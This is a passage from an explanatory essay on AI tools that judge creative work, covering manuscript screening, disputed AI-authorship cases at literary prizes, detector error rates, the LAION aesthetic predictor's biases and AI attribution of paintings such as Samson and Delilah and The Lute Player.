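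The software often predicted that Hudson would accept as many as half of the submissions, when he had room for about seven stories an issue. It also rejected most of the stories he chose. A random half of the submissions would probably have included more of his choices than the software's selection did. Hudson blames the small amount of data and the variety of the stories. The experiment did not use a language model, so it is weak evidence about current tools. But Hudson read all the submissions himself, so he could count the good stories that the software would have lost, and the vendors have not offered such a count.

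It is hard to find out how much publishers use these tools. Jane Friedman's *AI & the Slush Pile* describes a lot of experimenting but no implementation yet. Trilogy sells licences mainly to medium and large publishers, but Publishers Weekly names none that uses the scores. Trilogy's managing director, Alex Dare, expects the market to take a couple of years to develop. Publishers may prefer not to talk about it. Dorn (2026, *Publishers don't know how to deal with AI*) asked more than 30 book editors how they were handling AI-generated submissions, and none would tell her anything.

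### Rejections that nobody sees

An editor who reads manuscripts regardless of their AI scores can discover the tool's mistakes, such as a score of 41 out of 100 for a good manuscript. If the tool screens manuscripts first, the editor sees the bad ones it wrongly passed but not the good ones it wrongly rejected.

A screen can look better than it is to an editor who reads only the manuscripts it passes. In the previous section's example of 1,000 manuscripts, the tool's top 100 included about 43 of the 100 best. An editor who read those 100 would be pleased, because a random 100 would include only about 10 of the best. The other 57 of the best would be among the 900 that nobody read. Retraining the tool on the editor's decisions would not reveal them, since those decisions cover only manuscripts that passed. Someone would have to read a sample of the rejected ones.

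Dare describes the 94% to 97% of manuscripts that never get published as "a waste of potential". The same score could do less harm if a publisher used his tool to search its rejected manuscripts for books worth a second look, because the tool could then only add to the number that people read.

### Ten publishers with one score

A writer can normally try another publisher after a rejection. Suppose a manuscript has a 10% chance at each of ten publishers, which all decide independently. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. The chance of at least one acceptance is therefore

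1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. If all ten publishers follow the same score, the first decision settles the other nine, and the chance is only 10%. If five share a score and five decide separately, there are really six decisions, and the chance is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%.

Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, study it with examples from hiring. They call it a "systemic failure" when every decision-maker rejects the same person, and they divide the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that independent decisions would produce. A result of 1 means the rejections overlap no more than chance would predict. In the publishing example, the ratio under the shared score is 0.90 / 0.35, or about 2.6.

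Bommasani and colleagues also found that systems trained on the same data tended to fail the same people, while systems built on the same underlying model did so only sometimes. Publishers that bought different tools might therefore still reject the same manuscripts if those tools had learned from the same bestsellers. Human editors share tastes and prejudices too, so the 65% is probably too high for publishing without AI.

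A good objection to this calculation is that sharing a score changes which writers miss out, but not how many. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the number of jobs in a market does not depend on how employers choose people. Similarly, if ten publishers each have room for five novels and no two can publish the same one, they will publish 50 novels whether or not they share a score, because a publisher that loses its first choice will move down the list.

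The calculation works better for readings than for publications. If ten publishers each read 100 of the same 1,000 manuscripts, independent screens would give about 650 manuscripts at least one human reader, while a shared screen would give the same 100 manuscripts ten readers each. Hedden and Raghavan reply that being considered by a person does little good for someone who still gets rejected. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose work they are answering, thinks that people whom every screen excludes have a legitimate complaint if there is an easy alternative, such as adding some randomness to each firm's choices.

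Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about information more persuasive. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even when it is more accurate than the method each member would use alone. Different methods make different mistakes, so one employer can hire a good candidate whom another has overlooked. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm tends to favour familiar types of candidate. A shared algorithm also has advantages. Discrimination is easier to detect in one system than in many, and a single system could in theory combine several methods.

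This objection seems strong for publishing, where a tool that compares manuscripts with past bestsellers already favours familiar work. If one publisher rejects an unusual novel, a second will accept it only if it judges differently from the first. But such tools have few known users, so the risk still lies mostly in the future.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

Disputes over authorship have already affected prizes. The Commonwealth Short Story Prize, for unpublished fiction, received 7,806 entries in 2026. According to The Free Press (2026), readers and judges cut these to 200, then 25, then five regional winners. Granta magazine published the five stories online on 12 May. The Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, is about a poor farmer who plans to murder his wife. In the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026), the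 judge Sharma Taylor called Nazir's language "sublime" and "precise yet richly evocative".

Some readers thought the prose sounded like ChatGPT. On 18 May, Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who studies AI, ran the story through Pangram and posted that it looked as though "a 100% AI generated story" had won (quoted in Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026). Other people checked the remaining winners. Scroll.in reports that Pangram rated John Edward DeMicoli's story 100% AI-written and Sharon Aruparayil's 88%. A Pangram researcher said that none of the winning stories from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written.

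The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, defended its winners. Farook (2026) explained in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* on 19 May that the foundation did not put entries through AI checkers because uploading unpublished fiction raised problems of consent and ownership. All the shortlisted writers had stated that they used no AI. She wrote that the prize had to operate on "the principle of trust" until a reliable method appeared.

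Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, asked Claude whether the story was AI-generated. Claude concluded that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" (Rausing, 2026). But Claude also picked out a few passages as too oddly specific to fit the pattern, and suggested that the story might have a human core. Rausing cautioned that people might never know the truth and that Claude's criticism could reflect its own bias.

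Nazir denied using AI. In The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026), he says a chronic health condition makes it difficult to sit at a desk for long, so he dictates almost everything into his phone and then edits it lightly with a keyboard. Aruparayil also denied the accusation.

On 22 June, the foundation announced that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories" after interviewing all five winners about their creative process and examining drafts, notes and time-stamped documents (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). It had not used AI detectors. Granta stopped publishing the prize's winners and ended its external publishing partnerships. On 30 June, the judges named Nazir the overall winner. The foundation later postponed the opening of the next prize until January 2027 to review its rules.

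Pangram's result was therefore an allegation that the prize investigated and rejected. The foundation had evidence unavailable to a detector, but has described it only in general terms. Friedman pointed out that drafts are not conclusive either.

### Three other cases

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* before Hachette published it in Britain and planned an American edition. Hachette withdrew the book in March 2026 after readers accused Ballard of using AI. Dorn counts more than 180 uses of the word "sharp" in the novel. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* reports that Pangram rated it 78% AI-generated. Hachette's withdrawal did not establish who or what wrote the book.

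The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October 2026 for "The Blue Fighter". Five days later, The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged the whole story except for an excerpt from another writer's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. According to Briefly News' *Difficult Conversation*, the organisers examined data from his drafts and emails, and spoke to the editor who had first published the story. They did not use a detector. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that the organisers let the award stand in November and will ask publishers and shortlisted writers to declare any use of AI. The headline of Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) reports the finding as "no evidence" of generative AI, a weaker claim than the Commonwealth Foundation's.

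The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, reached the opposite conclusion about Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* and removed it from its longlist on 25 September. *Le prix Goncourt exclut le roman de Thélyson Orélien* (Bouhadjera, 2026) reports two reasons: Orélien had plagiarised in older texts, and several analyses indicated that AI had "in all likelihood" produced most of the novel. ČT24's *Hon na čarodějnice?* reports that he admitted plagiarism but denied using AI. Because the Académie gave both reasons together, its decision does not show that it would have excluded the novel on the AI evidence alone.

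### How detectors work

A trained detector learns from examples of human and AI writing and estimates which group a new text resembles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that Pangram, itself a language model, divides a text into segments and gives each a probability of being AI-written. Pangram then combines these probabilities into an overall score and a label. GPTZero, another widely used detector, also labels texts as human, AI or mixed.

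A percentage from a detector can mean different things. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), a book's score is the share of its segments that Pangram did not label as human:

score = 100 × flagged segments / all segments

A book with 50 of its 200 segments flagged would score 25%. That score would be the share of segments flagged, not the chance that a machine wrote the book. Reports that *Shy Girl* was "78% AI-generated" leave unclear whether the figure was a share or a probability.

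Someone also has to choose a cut-off score. A low one catches more AI writing but produces more false positives, which are human texts wrongly flagged as AI. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* tested both detectors on 330 literary excerpts, 150 of them by trained writers. With a few exceptions, Pangram scored human excerpts 0 and AI excerpts 1. The researchers chose a cut-off of 0.9 to reduce false positives.

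### What the tests found

Recent tests suggest that good detectors seldom flag text that people wrote without AI. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram's false-positive rate was 0.00%, and it caught 96.7% of the fully AI-written texts. Leading language models also produced few false positives when researchers asked them to judge authorship. These results make Rausing's question to Claude more reasonable than her critics allowed, though nobody knows the error rate of a single informal question.

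*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) included creative fiction among five types of text and reported average accuracy of 98.2% for Pangram and 90.9% for GPTZero. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither detector flagged any of 200 human texts. That is encouraging, but the test is too small to confirm Pangram's claimed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. A detector with a true rate of 1.5% would still flag none of 200 human texts about once in 20 tries.

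Detectors have much more trouble with mixed writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested them on the abstracts of research papers:

| Text | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Originals from 2013 to 2015 | 0% | 0% |
| The same period, lightly edited by AI | 64% | 38% |
| Originals from 2023 to 2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| The same period, lightly edited by AI | 80% | 49% |

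The flags on recent originals may not be mistakes, since the researchers who wrote those abstracts could have used AI. The results for light editing are harder to interpret, because Pangram correctly detected AI use in text that a person had originally written. A writer who asks a chatbot to tidy some sentences might honestly claim to have written the story. A detector cannot determine whether that is cheating, because it depends on the rules of the prize.

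*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two AI detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled the essays "AI", but their false-positive rates were much higher when "mixed" labels also counted. A prize that disqualified entries for either label would make more false accusations than one that acted only on "AI".

Using several detectors helps less than it might seem. Philippe Claudel, the president of the Académie Goncourt, defended its decision by saying that all the detectors agreed, according to RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). Agreement is some evidence, but detectors trained on similar examples can make the same mistakes. Detectors also disagree fairly often. In the newspaper study, Pangram and GPTZero gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those only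 Pangram found AI.

People who want to avoid detection can often do so. In the study of abstracts, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI rewrites after researchers ran them through software that makes text seem more human. Routine checks may therefore catch careless users of AI more often than determined cheats.

### False accusations among 7,806 entries

Even a small false-positive rate matters when a prize has thousands of entries. If every entrant is honest, the expected number of false accusations is the number of entries multiplied by that rate.

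| False-positive rate | All 7,806 entries | 25 shortlisted stories | 5 winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.01% | 0.78 | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the prize would wrongly accuse about 78 people. At 0.01%, the expected number would be less than one, but there would still be about a 54% chance of at least one false accusation. Checking only the shortlist would make false accusations rare at either rate.

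The chance that a flagged writer is innocent also depends on how many entrants use AI. Suppose the detector flags 96.7% of AI-written stories and 1% of human-written ones. If 5% of the 7,806 entries were AI-written, it would flag about 377 of those and 74 human-written ones, so about one flag in six would be wrong. If only 0.5% were AI-written, it would flag about 38 of those and 78 human-written ones, so about two flags in three would be wrong.

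If its mistakes are independent, a detector with a 1% error rate would flag three or more of five honest winners only about once in 100,000 contests. Random error is therefore an unlikely explanation for Pangram's three flags in the Commonwealth prize. But the calculation would not apply if the mistakes had a common cause, such as a writing style that the detector misreads. Either way, the calculation cannot show that any particular writer used AI.

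AI detectors' mistakes can fall heavily on one group of writers. In a 2023 Stanford study, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers (Lefterescu, 2026, *Scriitor premiat, acuzat că ar fi folosit inteligența artificială*). The study did not include Pangram, and detectors have improved since. In the Caine case, Pangram rated 25 earlier winning stories and an older story by Kundizeza as human, according to 24tv.ua's *Штучний інтелект знову переміг*, which is some evidence against a simple bias. However, older published stories might have been among the human examples Pangram was trained on, which would make them an easy test.

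### Machine-written and bad

Whether a machine wrote a text and whether the text is bad are separate questions. The Commonwealth judges praised Nazir's story before anyone questioned who wrote it. Claudel enjoyed Orélien's novel and said he never suspected AI while reading it. If a detector's AI flag on either work were correct, the judges would have been wrong about who wrote it, but the sentences they admired would be the same.

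Clichés are only weak evidence that a writer cheated by using AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja oskarża pisarzy o oszustwa* (2026) lists some of the features that online accusers look for, including dashes, elaborate metaphors and groups of three. Human writers used all of these long before ChatGPT. A critic still has a reason to mark down a story full of stock phrases, whether or not AI wrote it.

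A prize can still reasonably exclude a good story because a machine wrote it. The Académie Goncourt says its purpose is to reward literature by men and women, while a new French prize, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, is for books written with AI. The same novel could be ineligible for one and qualify for the other. It would be better for prizes to judge merit before they check authorship, since Haverals and Martin found in experiments that an authorship label alone can change what people think of a text.

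### Routine checks

The main argument for routine checks is that somebody will probably run a winning story through a detector after publication anyway, and could post the result, as happened to Nazir. A prize that checked its shortlist first could question the writer in private. Human readers are not a substitute, because although at least seven people read each Commonwealth winner, none of them can be sure of recognising AI prose.

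Routine checks would also treat writers more equally. ActuaLitté's *Thélyson Orélien exclu du Goncourt* argues that if the Académie accepted a detector's evidence against one novel, it should have tested the other 15 longlisted novels in the same way. Rzeczpospolita cites CNN's observation that most of the accused writers belong to ethnic minorities. That could be because detectors make more mistakes with their work, or because people check it more often. Testing everyone would end the selective checking but not the detectors' mistakes.

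Lack of consent is one of the strongest arguments against screening manuscripts with AI. Unpublished fiction belongs to its author, and prize organisers who upload it to a company's server take a risk with someone else's work. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, also objects that earlier Commonwealth winners' stories were put through Pangram without their express permission. Organisers could ask for permission in the entry rules, but writers who want to enter would have little choice about giving it.

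Checks also put the burden of proof on writers. Someone who dictates, writes by hand or deletes old drafts may have little to show an investigator. Kundizeza found it easier to explain his work to the prize's reviewers than to people online who trusted the software, and called the accusations "another form of gatekeeping".

On the present evidence, checking only the shortlist, with the writers' consent, is easier to defend than checking every entry. It would produce far fewer false accusations, and the organisers would have time to interview each flagged writer and look at drafts before announcing a winner. Someone would still have to decide how much AI editing the rules allow.

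## Artistic value: taste, price and attribution

People ask AI systems whether people will like an artwork, what it will sell for, who made it and how good it is. These are separate questions, and the answers can differ even for one painting, such as *Samson and Delilah* in London's National Gallery.

In 1929 a seller offered *Samson and Delilah* as the work of Gerrit van Honthorst, a Dutch follower of Caravaggio. The scholar Ludwig Burchard immediately declared it a Rubens (Elgammal and Finnefrock, 2021, *Is AI really ready to solve the problems*). The National Gallery in London bought it in 1980 for $5.4 million, then the third-highest price ever paid for an artwork at auction (Smithsonian Magazine, *Did Peter Paul Rubens Really Paint 'Samson and Delilah'?*). In 2021 the Swiss company Art Recognition used AI to estimate a 91.78% probability that Rubens did not paint it.

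On its web page *Peter Paul Rubens, 'Samson and Delilah', about 1609-10*, the National Gallery praises Delilah's glowing flesh and the drama of the flickering light. The painting would still have those qualities if it turned out not to be by Rubens, but it would lose much of its market value. Whether people like it is a separate question, which the gallery could investigate by asking its visitors.

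People often judge who made a picture by how good they think it is. *The National Gallery's 'Samson and Delilah'*, on the campaign website In Rubens' Name, quotes the film-maker Terry Gilliam, who took the cropping of Samson's toes as a sign that no master painted the picture. People also judge how good a picture is by who they think made it. Semafor's *Monet bait and switch sparks debate on art and AI* describes a user on X who posted a real Monet from 1915 as a picture "in the style of Monet" and asked why it was inferior to the real thing. Hundreds of people replied with faults, such as a lack of texture. The question invited criticism, so the replies are weaker evidence than the labelling experiments by Haverals and Martin.

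### Predicting what people like

An aesthetic predictor is a model that estimates how highly people would rate an image. One of the most widely used is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, built it for LAION, the non-profit he founded to create open AI datasets. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed how he made it and tested what it favours.

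Schuhmann started with three sets of images that people had rated from 1 to 10:

| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 photographs | 210.1 | Users of an English-language photography contest site |
| SAC | 146,372 AI-generated pictures | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 images from the web | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

A second AI model, called CLIP, turned each image into a list of numbers that represent its content. The predictor then learned how much weight to give each number so that its output came close to the image's average rating. In simplified form, its score for a new image is a weighted sum:

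score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where the *x*s are CLIP's numbers for the image and training sets the weights, *w*, and the constant, *b*.

LAION used the predictor to sort 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. About 1.2 billion images with English captions scored at least 4.5, and only about 625,000 scored 6.5 or more. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its picture generator, Stable Diffusion, on images selected using these scores. The predictor could therefore affect the kinds of pictures Stable Diffusion produced.

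Averaging the ratings discards disagreement. A photograph that ten people each rate 5 has the same average as one that gets five 1s and five 9s. The researchers who compiled AVA found that photographs with more divided votes tended to be unconventional, but the predictor learned only from the averages. The contest votes also measured how well a photograph suited a theme. Photographs for themes such as fear tended to get lower marks, so the predictor may have learned to give disturbing subjects lower scores.

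Some raters also had much more influence than others. The two smaller datasets supplied about 40% of the training images but only about 0.4% of the ratings. At least half the images in each had just one rating, so one enthusiast's opinion could count as much as the average of 200 photographers' votes. Schuhmann combined the datasets according to what he called his "subjective taste". He acknowledged the predictor's limits and invited others to improve it, but by January 2026 LAION had not released a replacement.

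### Whose taste the scores carry

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 images from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, and found a strong preference for realistic scenes. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of French city scenes. Only one of 762 Picassos and none of 479 Dalís scored that high. None of 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6.

They also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, of which only 177 reached 6.5. Hokusai and Hiroshige, the Japanese printmakers, accounted for 55 of these. These are the results for some of the museum's departments:

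| Department | Images | Median score | Images scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor judges art by white, Western tastes. The museum scores are less clear evidence of this than the WikiArt scores are of a bias towards realism. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, had the lowest median of any department, and European sculpture scored about the same as the art of Africa, the Americas and Oceania. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may arise because the predictor scores flat pictures higher than photographs of objects.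 Comparing paintings with paintings would separate the two explanations better. Either way, a developer who kept only images scoring above 6.5 would lose nearly all of this non-Western art except the Japanese prints and photographs.

The audit also found that captions of LAION images scoring 6.5 or more mentioned women more often than expected by chance, and men or LGBTQ+ people less often. This is weaker evidence than the scores for known artworks, because captions are an imperfect guide to what a picture shows.

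Researchers also use the predictor to assess AI-generated images. This can be circular, because a generator trained on pictures the predictor scored highly may score well for producing similar ones. It is hard to know how much LAION's scores influenced current generators. The documentation for a 2024 version of Stable Diffusion, for example, mentions only "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data. The detailed evidence here comes from one audit of one predictor, and others may score images differently.

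### How AI attribution works

AI attribution also starts with labelled pictures, but the labels record who made each work. In *Masterpiece or cheap copy?*, Holland describes the method used by Art Recognition, a company that has built models for more than 200 artists. Its art historians collect one set of photographs of the artist's accepted works and another of similar works not by the artist, including forgeries, pupils' copies and AI-generated imitations. Its developers add altered versions of each photograph, for example with different lighting, and divide the images into small squares called patches. The model may learn about brushstrokes from a patch of plain background and about composition from a wider view.

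Training adjusts the model until it can separate the two sets. The model then uses a photograph of the disputed painting to estimate the probability that the artist made it. It can also assess parts of a painting separately, which is useful when a master shared the work with assistants. Art Recognition concluded that someone else had painted part of *The Polish Rider*, which is usually attributed to Rembrandt, but it gave some sections a 69% to 83% chance of being by him.

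Dividing images of paintings into patches gives a model more training examples, but they still come from the same paintings, and some artists have few surviving works. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, reports that Art Recognition used only about 20 confirmed works when it assessed two paintings attributed to Jan van Eyck in February 2026. The paintings scored 91% and 86% against van Eyck's authorship.

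Elgammal and Finnefrock, who both work on attribution technology, warn that a model may also learn to recognise a museum's camera or a file's compression instead of the artist's brushwork. If most of the accepted works came from one photographic campaign, the model could reject a genuine painting photographed elsewhere.

### Why the probability depends on the comparison set

An attribution model compares a painting with works its developers chose, which cannot cover every artist who might have made it. Choosing different works can change the probability the model gives for an attribution.

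Suppose that strong light from one side appears in 90% of Caravaggio's paintings, 10% of paintings by unrelated artists and 80% of those by his close followers. A simple model considers only this feature and has equal numbers of accepted and rejected works. If the rejected works are by unrelated artists, the probability that a painting with this lighting is a Caravaggio is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

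If they are by close followers, it is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

The painting is the same in both calculations.

*Art Authentication with Vision Transformers* (Schaerf, 2023) compared two types of model on paintings by Van Gogh. One performed better when the comparison set mixed imitations with works by artists of similar style. The other performed better when the set contained only imitations, with just over 85% accuracy. A company could therefore choose its model based on the fakes it expected to see.

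As with flagged prize entries, the proportion of genuine works among those submitted also matters. Jane Kallir, the leading expert on the Austrian artist Egon Schiele, writes that her institute receives more than 100 submissions a year and that about 95% are fakes, forgeries or misattributions (Kallir (2026), in *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?*, gives these figures). Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of genuine and other works gives one submission a score of 85.7%. Those are odds of about 6 to 1 in favour. But if there is only one genuine work for every 19 others, the odds become

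6 × 1/19 ≈ 0.32

or a probability of about 24%. An expert with good ownership records for the work could reasonably start from better odds.

Even this calculation assumes that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 85.7% of works with that score are genuine. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can’t tell you* points out that neural networks can be highly confident and poorly calibrated. Checking a model's calibration would require many hard-to-attribute paintings whose makers are known from independent evidence, and such paintings are scarce.

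### The de Brécy Tondo

The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Madonna and Child by an unknown artist. In January 2023 researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham announced that they had used facial recognition to compare it with Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. The Art Newspaper's *Clearly a copy from the 19th century* (2023) reports a 97% similarity between the two Madonnas. The University of Bradford's *Mystery portrait is “undoubtedly” Raphael masterpiece, according to new scientific analysis* presented the result as making it nearly certain that Raphael was the artist.

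Art Recognition then analysed the painting and found an 85% probability that Raphael did not paint it. The 97% figure measures how similar the faces are, not the chance that the same person painted them, and a good copy of Raphael's Madonna should have a similar face. In *Raphael*, Art Recognition gives the similarity as 95% and argues that facial recognition is designed to match faces despite differences in lighting and quality. That makes it badly suited to distinguishing an original from a copy.

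Hassan Ugail, who led the Bradford analysis, built a second model that analysed the whole picture. In Bradford Council's *Exhibition of painting undoubtedly a Raphael extended*, he says that it also identified the Tondo as "most likely by Raphael". Art Recognition replied that his model was trained on 49 images, compared with more than 100 for its own, and that his comparison set contained no imitations of Madonna paintings. The objection is strong, since such a model could classify a Madonna as a Raphael simply because the alternatives looked less like one.

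Ugail, Stork and colleagues described the peer-reviewed version of Ugail's method in *Deep transfer learning for visual analysis and attribution of paintings by Raphael*. It reached 98% accuracy in its own tests, according to Navigating.art. But the comparison works were by other named painters, so the figure is little evidence of how well the method detects later copies. Old Master scholars also questioned the Tondo's attribution. Art Recognition published its Raphael dataset, which lets other researchers examine its choices.

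### *Samson and Delilah*

Cascone reports that Art Recognition compared *Samson and Delilah* with 148 uncontested Rubens paintings for its 2021 analysis. Art Recognition also gave Rubens's landscape *A View of Het Steen in the Early Morning* a 98.76% probability of being authentic. This result was expected, but the test was easy because nobody seriously disputes the landscape's attribution.

Elgammal and Finnefrock objected that Art Recognition had not published its methods in a peer-reviewed journal and that the probabilities were oddly precise. They also pointed out that Rubens ran a large workshop where several assistants could work on one painting. A single probability that "Rubens" painted the picture cannot show which parts he painted himself.

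The National Gallery told Holland that an extensive study by its curators and scientists provides compelling evidence for the attribution to Rubens, and that no Rubens specialist has doubted it. The second claim depends on who counts as a specialist. *In Rubens' Name* quotes Neil MacGregor, a former director of the gallery, as saying in 1997 that research by Kasia Pisarek raised "serious questions that I cannot easily answer". The campaign's open letter now cites the AI result as a reason for a public debate, but doesn't mention the comparison set or the lack of peer review.

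### The *Lute Player*

Three versions of Caravaggio's *The Lute Player* are known. Art historians have broadly accepted the versions in the Hermitage Museum and the Wildenstein Collection as his, and considered the one from Badminton House in England a copy. In September 2025 the AI authentication company Art Recognition gave the Badminton version an 85.7% probability of being by Caravaggio and the Wildenstein version 38%. Keith Christiansen, a former curator at the Metropolitan Museum, disputed both conclusions.

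The three compositions are almost identical, so composition alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 85.7% and 38%. The model may have detected Caravaggio's brushwork, or it may have responded to later restoration, varnish or the quality of the photographs. The scores cannot show which explanation is right, and Art Recognition's chief executive, Carina Popovici, told Holland that the company does not know for sure how its models reach their conclusions.

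Art Recognition's *Caravaggio's Lute Player* calls the company's analysis a "tie breaker" and says that it agrees with archival and technical research by the art historian Clovis Whitfield. *Caravaggio gets the AI Treatment* (Busiakiewicz, 2025) reports that Whitfield owns the Badminton painting, which Art Recognition's article does not mention. His ownership does not make his research wrong, but readers should know that he has a financial interest in the attribution.

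### Connoisseurs and companies

Kallir mainly objects that attribution requires more than visual resemblance. Experts also examine the paper or canvas, the ownership records and how a work fits into the artist's development. She accepts that AI could assist them, but doubts that it will ever authenticate art reliably by itself. Her claim that art is "inherently subjective" is less persuasive here, because whether Schiele made a drawing is a question of fact.

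The art historian Sharon Hecker told Holland that other researchers should be able to repeat an analysis with the same data and get the same result. They usually cannot, because the companies keep their models and datasets private.

Popovici replies that the datasets are "the product of scholarly expertise" and that AI should be one of the experts' tools. This answers the charge that AI ignores art history, but it also means that experts' mistakes are passed on to the model. If they have wrongly accepted a painting, the model is trained to treat it as an example of the artist's style. Calling AI a "tie breaker" also claims more than calling it a "tool", since a tie breaker settles the matter.

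Popovici's better argument is that human experts make mistakes. Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger convicted of a multimillion-dollar fraud, fooled experts, galleries and auction houses for years. She says that her company's models identified every Beltracchi painting they analysed as fake. But a tool that rejected everything would also pass that test, so the models' record on genuine works matters too. Art Recognition gave a disputed Van Gogh self-portrait in Oslo a 97% chance of being genuine, and later conventional research supported that result, but one success is too few to establish an error rate.

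Art Recognition also helped write proposed rules for its own industry. *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in Art Authentication* (Popovici, Tarsis and colleagues, 2025), which the company co-wrote with the non-profit Center for Art Law, sets out guidelines for collectors and institutions. The company's experience is useful, but a fully independent body would be better placed to set the standards the company has to meet.

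### What a name does to the price

The Badminton *Lute Player* sold for £71,000 in 2001 as a work from Caravaggio's circle. eWeek's *AI Declares £71,000 ‘Copy’ a Genuine Caravaggio* reports that another newly discovered Caravaggio was valued at nearly £96 million in 2019, about 1,350 times as much. The paintings differ and a valuation is not a sale, but the gap suggests how much a famous name can add to a painting's value.

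An AI model trained on past sales could estimate a work's price from what buyers paid for works with similar subjects, sizes and attributions. If a Caravaggio masterpiece were catalogued as "circle of Caravaggio", the model might correctly predict a low price because buyers would believe the wrong attribution. A price estimate is at least easy to check when the work sells, unlike most disputed attributions.

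Buyers pay for an attribution that other buyers and scholars will accept, and Christiansen's opposition could still put them off, so the *Lute Player* can't be valued at £82 million by multiplying £96 million by 85.7%. There is little evidence so far that AI attributions affect prices. In late 2024 a Swiss auction house used Art Recognition's research to support the sale of three works. One of them, a watercolour attributed to Marianne von Werefkin, sold for 15,000 Swiss francs, or about $19,600. Popovici said there was little other evidence for its attribution, but nobody knows what it would have sold for without the AI report.

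### Curating and selection

AI verdicts have also influenced what museums show. Cartwright Hall in Bradford put the de Brécy Tondo on public display for the first time in 2023, after the facial recognition result, although Old Master scholars had not accepted the attribution. The gallery's managers still made the decision, but the AI result gave them a reason to show the painting as a probable Raphael.

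In 2023, the Nasher Museum of Art at Duke University used ChatGPT to curate an exhibition. Choosing works for an exhibition is closer to judging their quality than attribution is, though curators also choose works to suit a theme or fit together in a room. The exhibition shows that a museum can use a language model to select works, but not that the selection is good. In a useful test, curators and a model would choose from the same collection, and other curators would assess the selections without knowing which were the model's.

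There is even less evidence on whether AI can judge artistic quality. The LAION predictor estimates how much people will like an image, and Art Recognition's models estimate who made it. Neither gives the kind of reasons a critic would, such as why the torchlight in *Samson and Delilah* makes the betrayal more frightening.

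## Historical accuracy

A history can be accurate in its individual statements, its use of evidence and its account as a whole. An individual statement, such as a statement about a date or a name, is accurate if it matches what happened. Using evidence accurately means citing sources that support the claim and asking who produced them, when and why. The philosopher R. G. Collingwood insisted that historians should question their sources and not simply believe them as authorities. The account as a whole is accurate if its selection of facts, emphasis and explanation of causes give a fair picture of events.

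The number of wrong dates in a book about a war doesn't show how well the book explains the war. AI tools are best at checking single statements, partly because these are easy to look up.

### A misleading passage made of true sentences

Here is a short account of the Irish famine of the 1840s:

> A potato disease reached Ireland in 1845 and ruined much of the crop in several of the following years. The British government bought maize from America and set up public works that employed about 700,000 people at their peak. In the summer of 1847, government soup kitchens fed up to three million people a day. About a million people died in the famine.

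Every sentence is true, but together they suggest that the government did nearly all it could. They leave out that it closed the soup kitchens in the autumn of 1847, while people were still starving, that it moved most of the cost of relief onto Irish taxpayers, and that Ireland went on exporting food.

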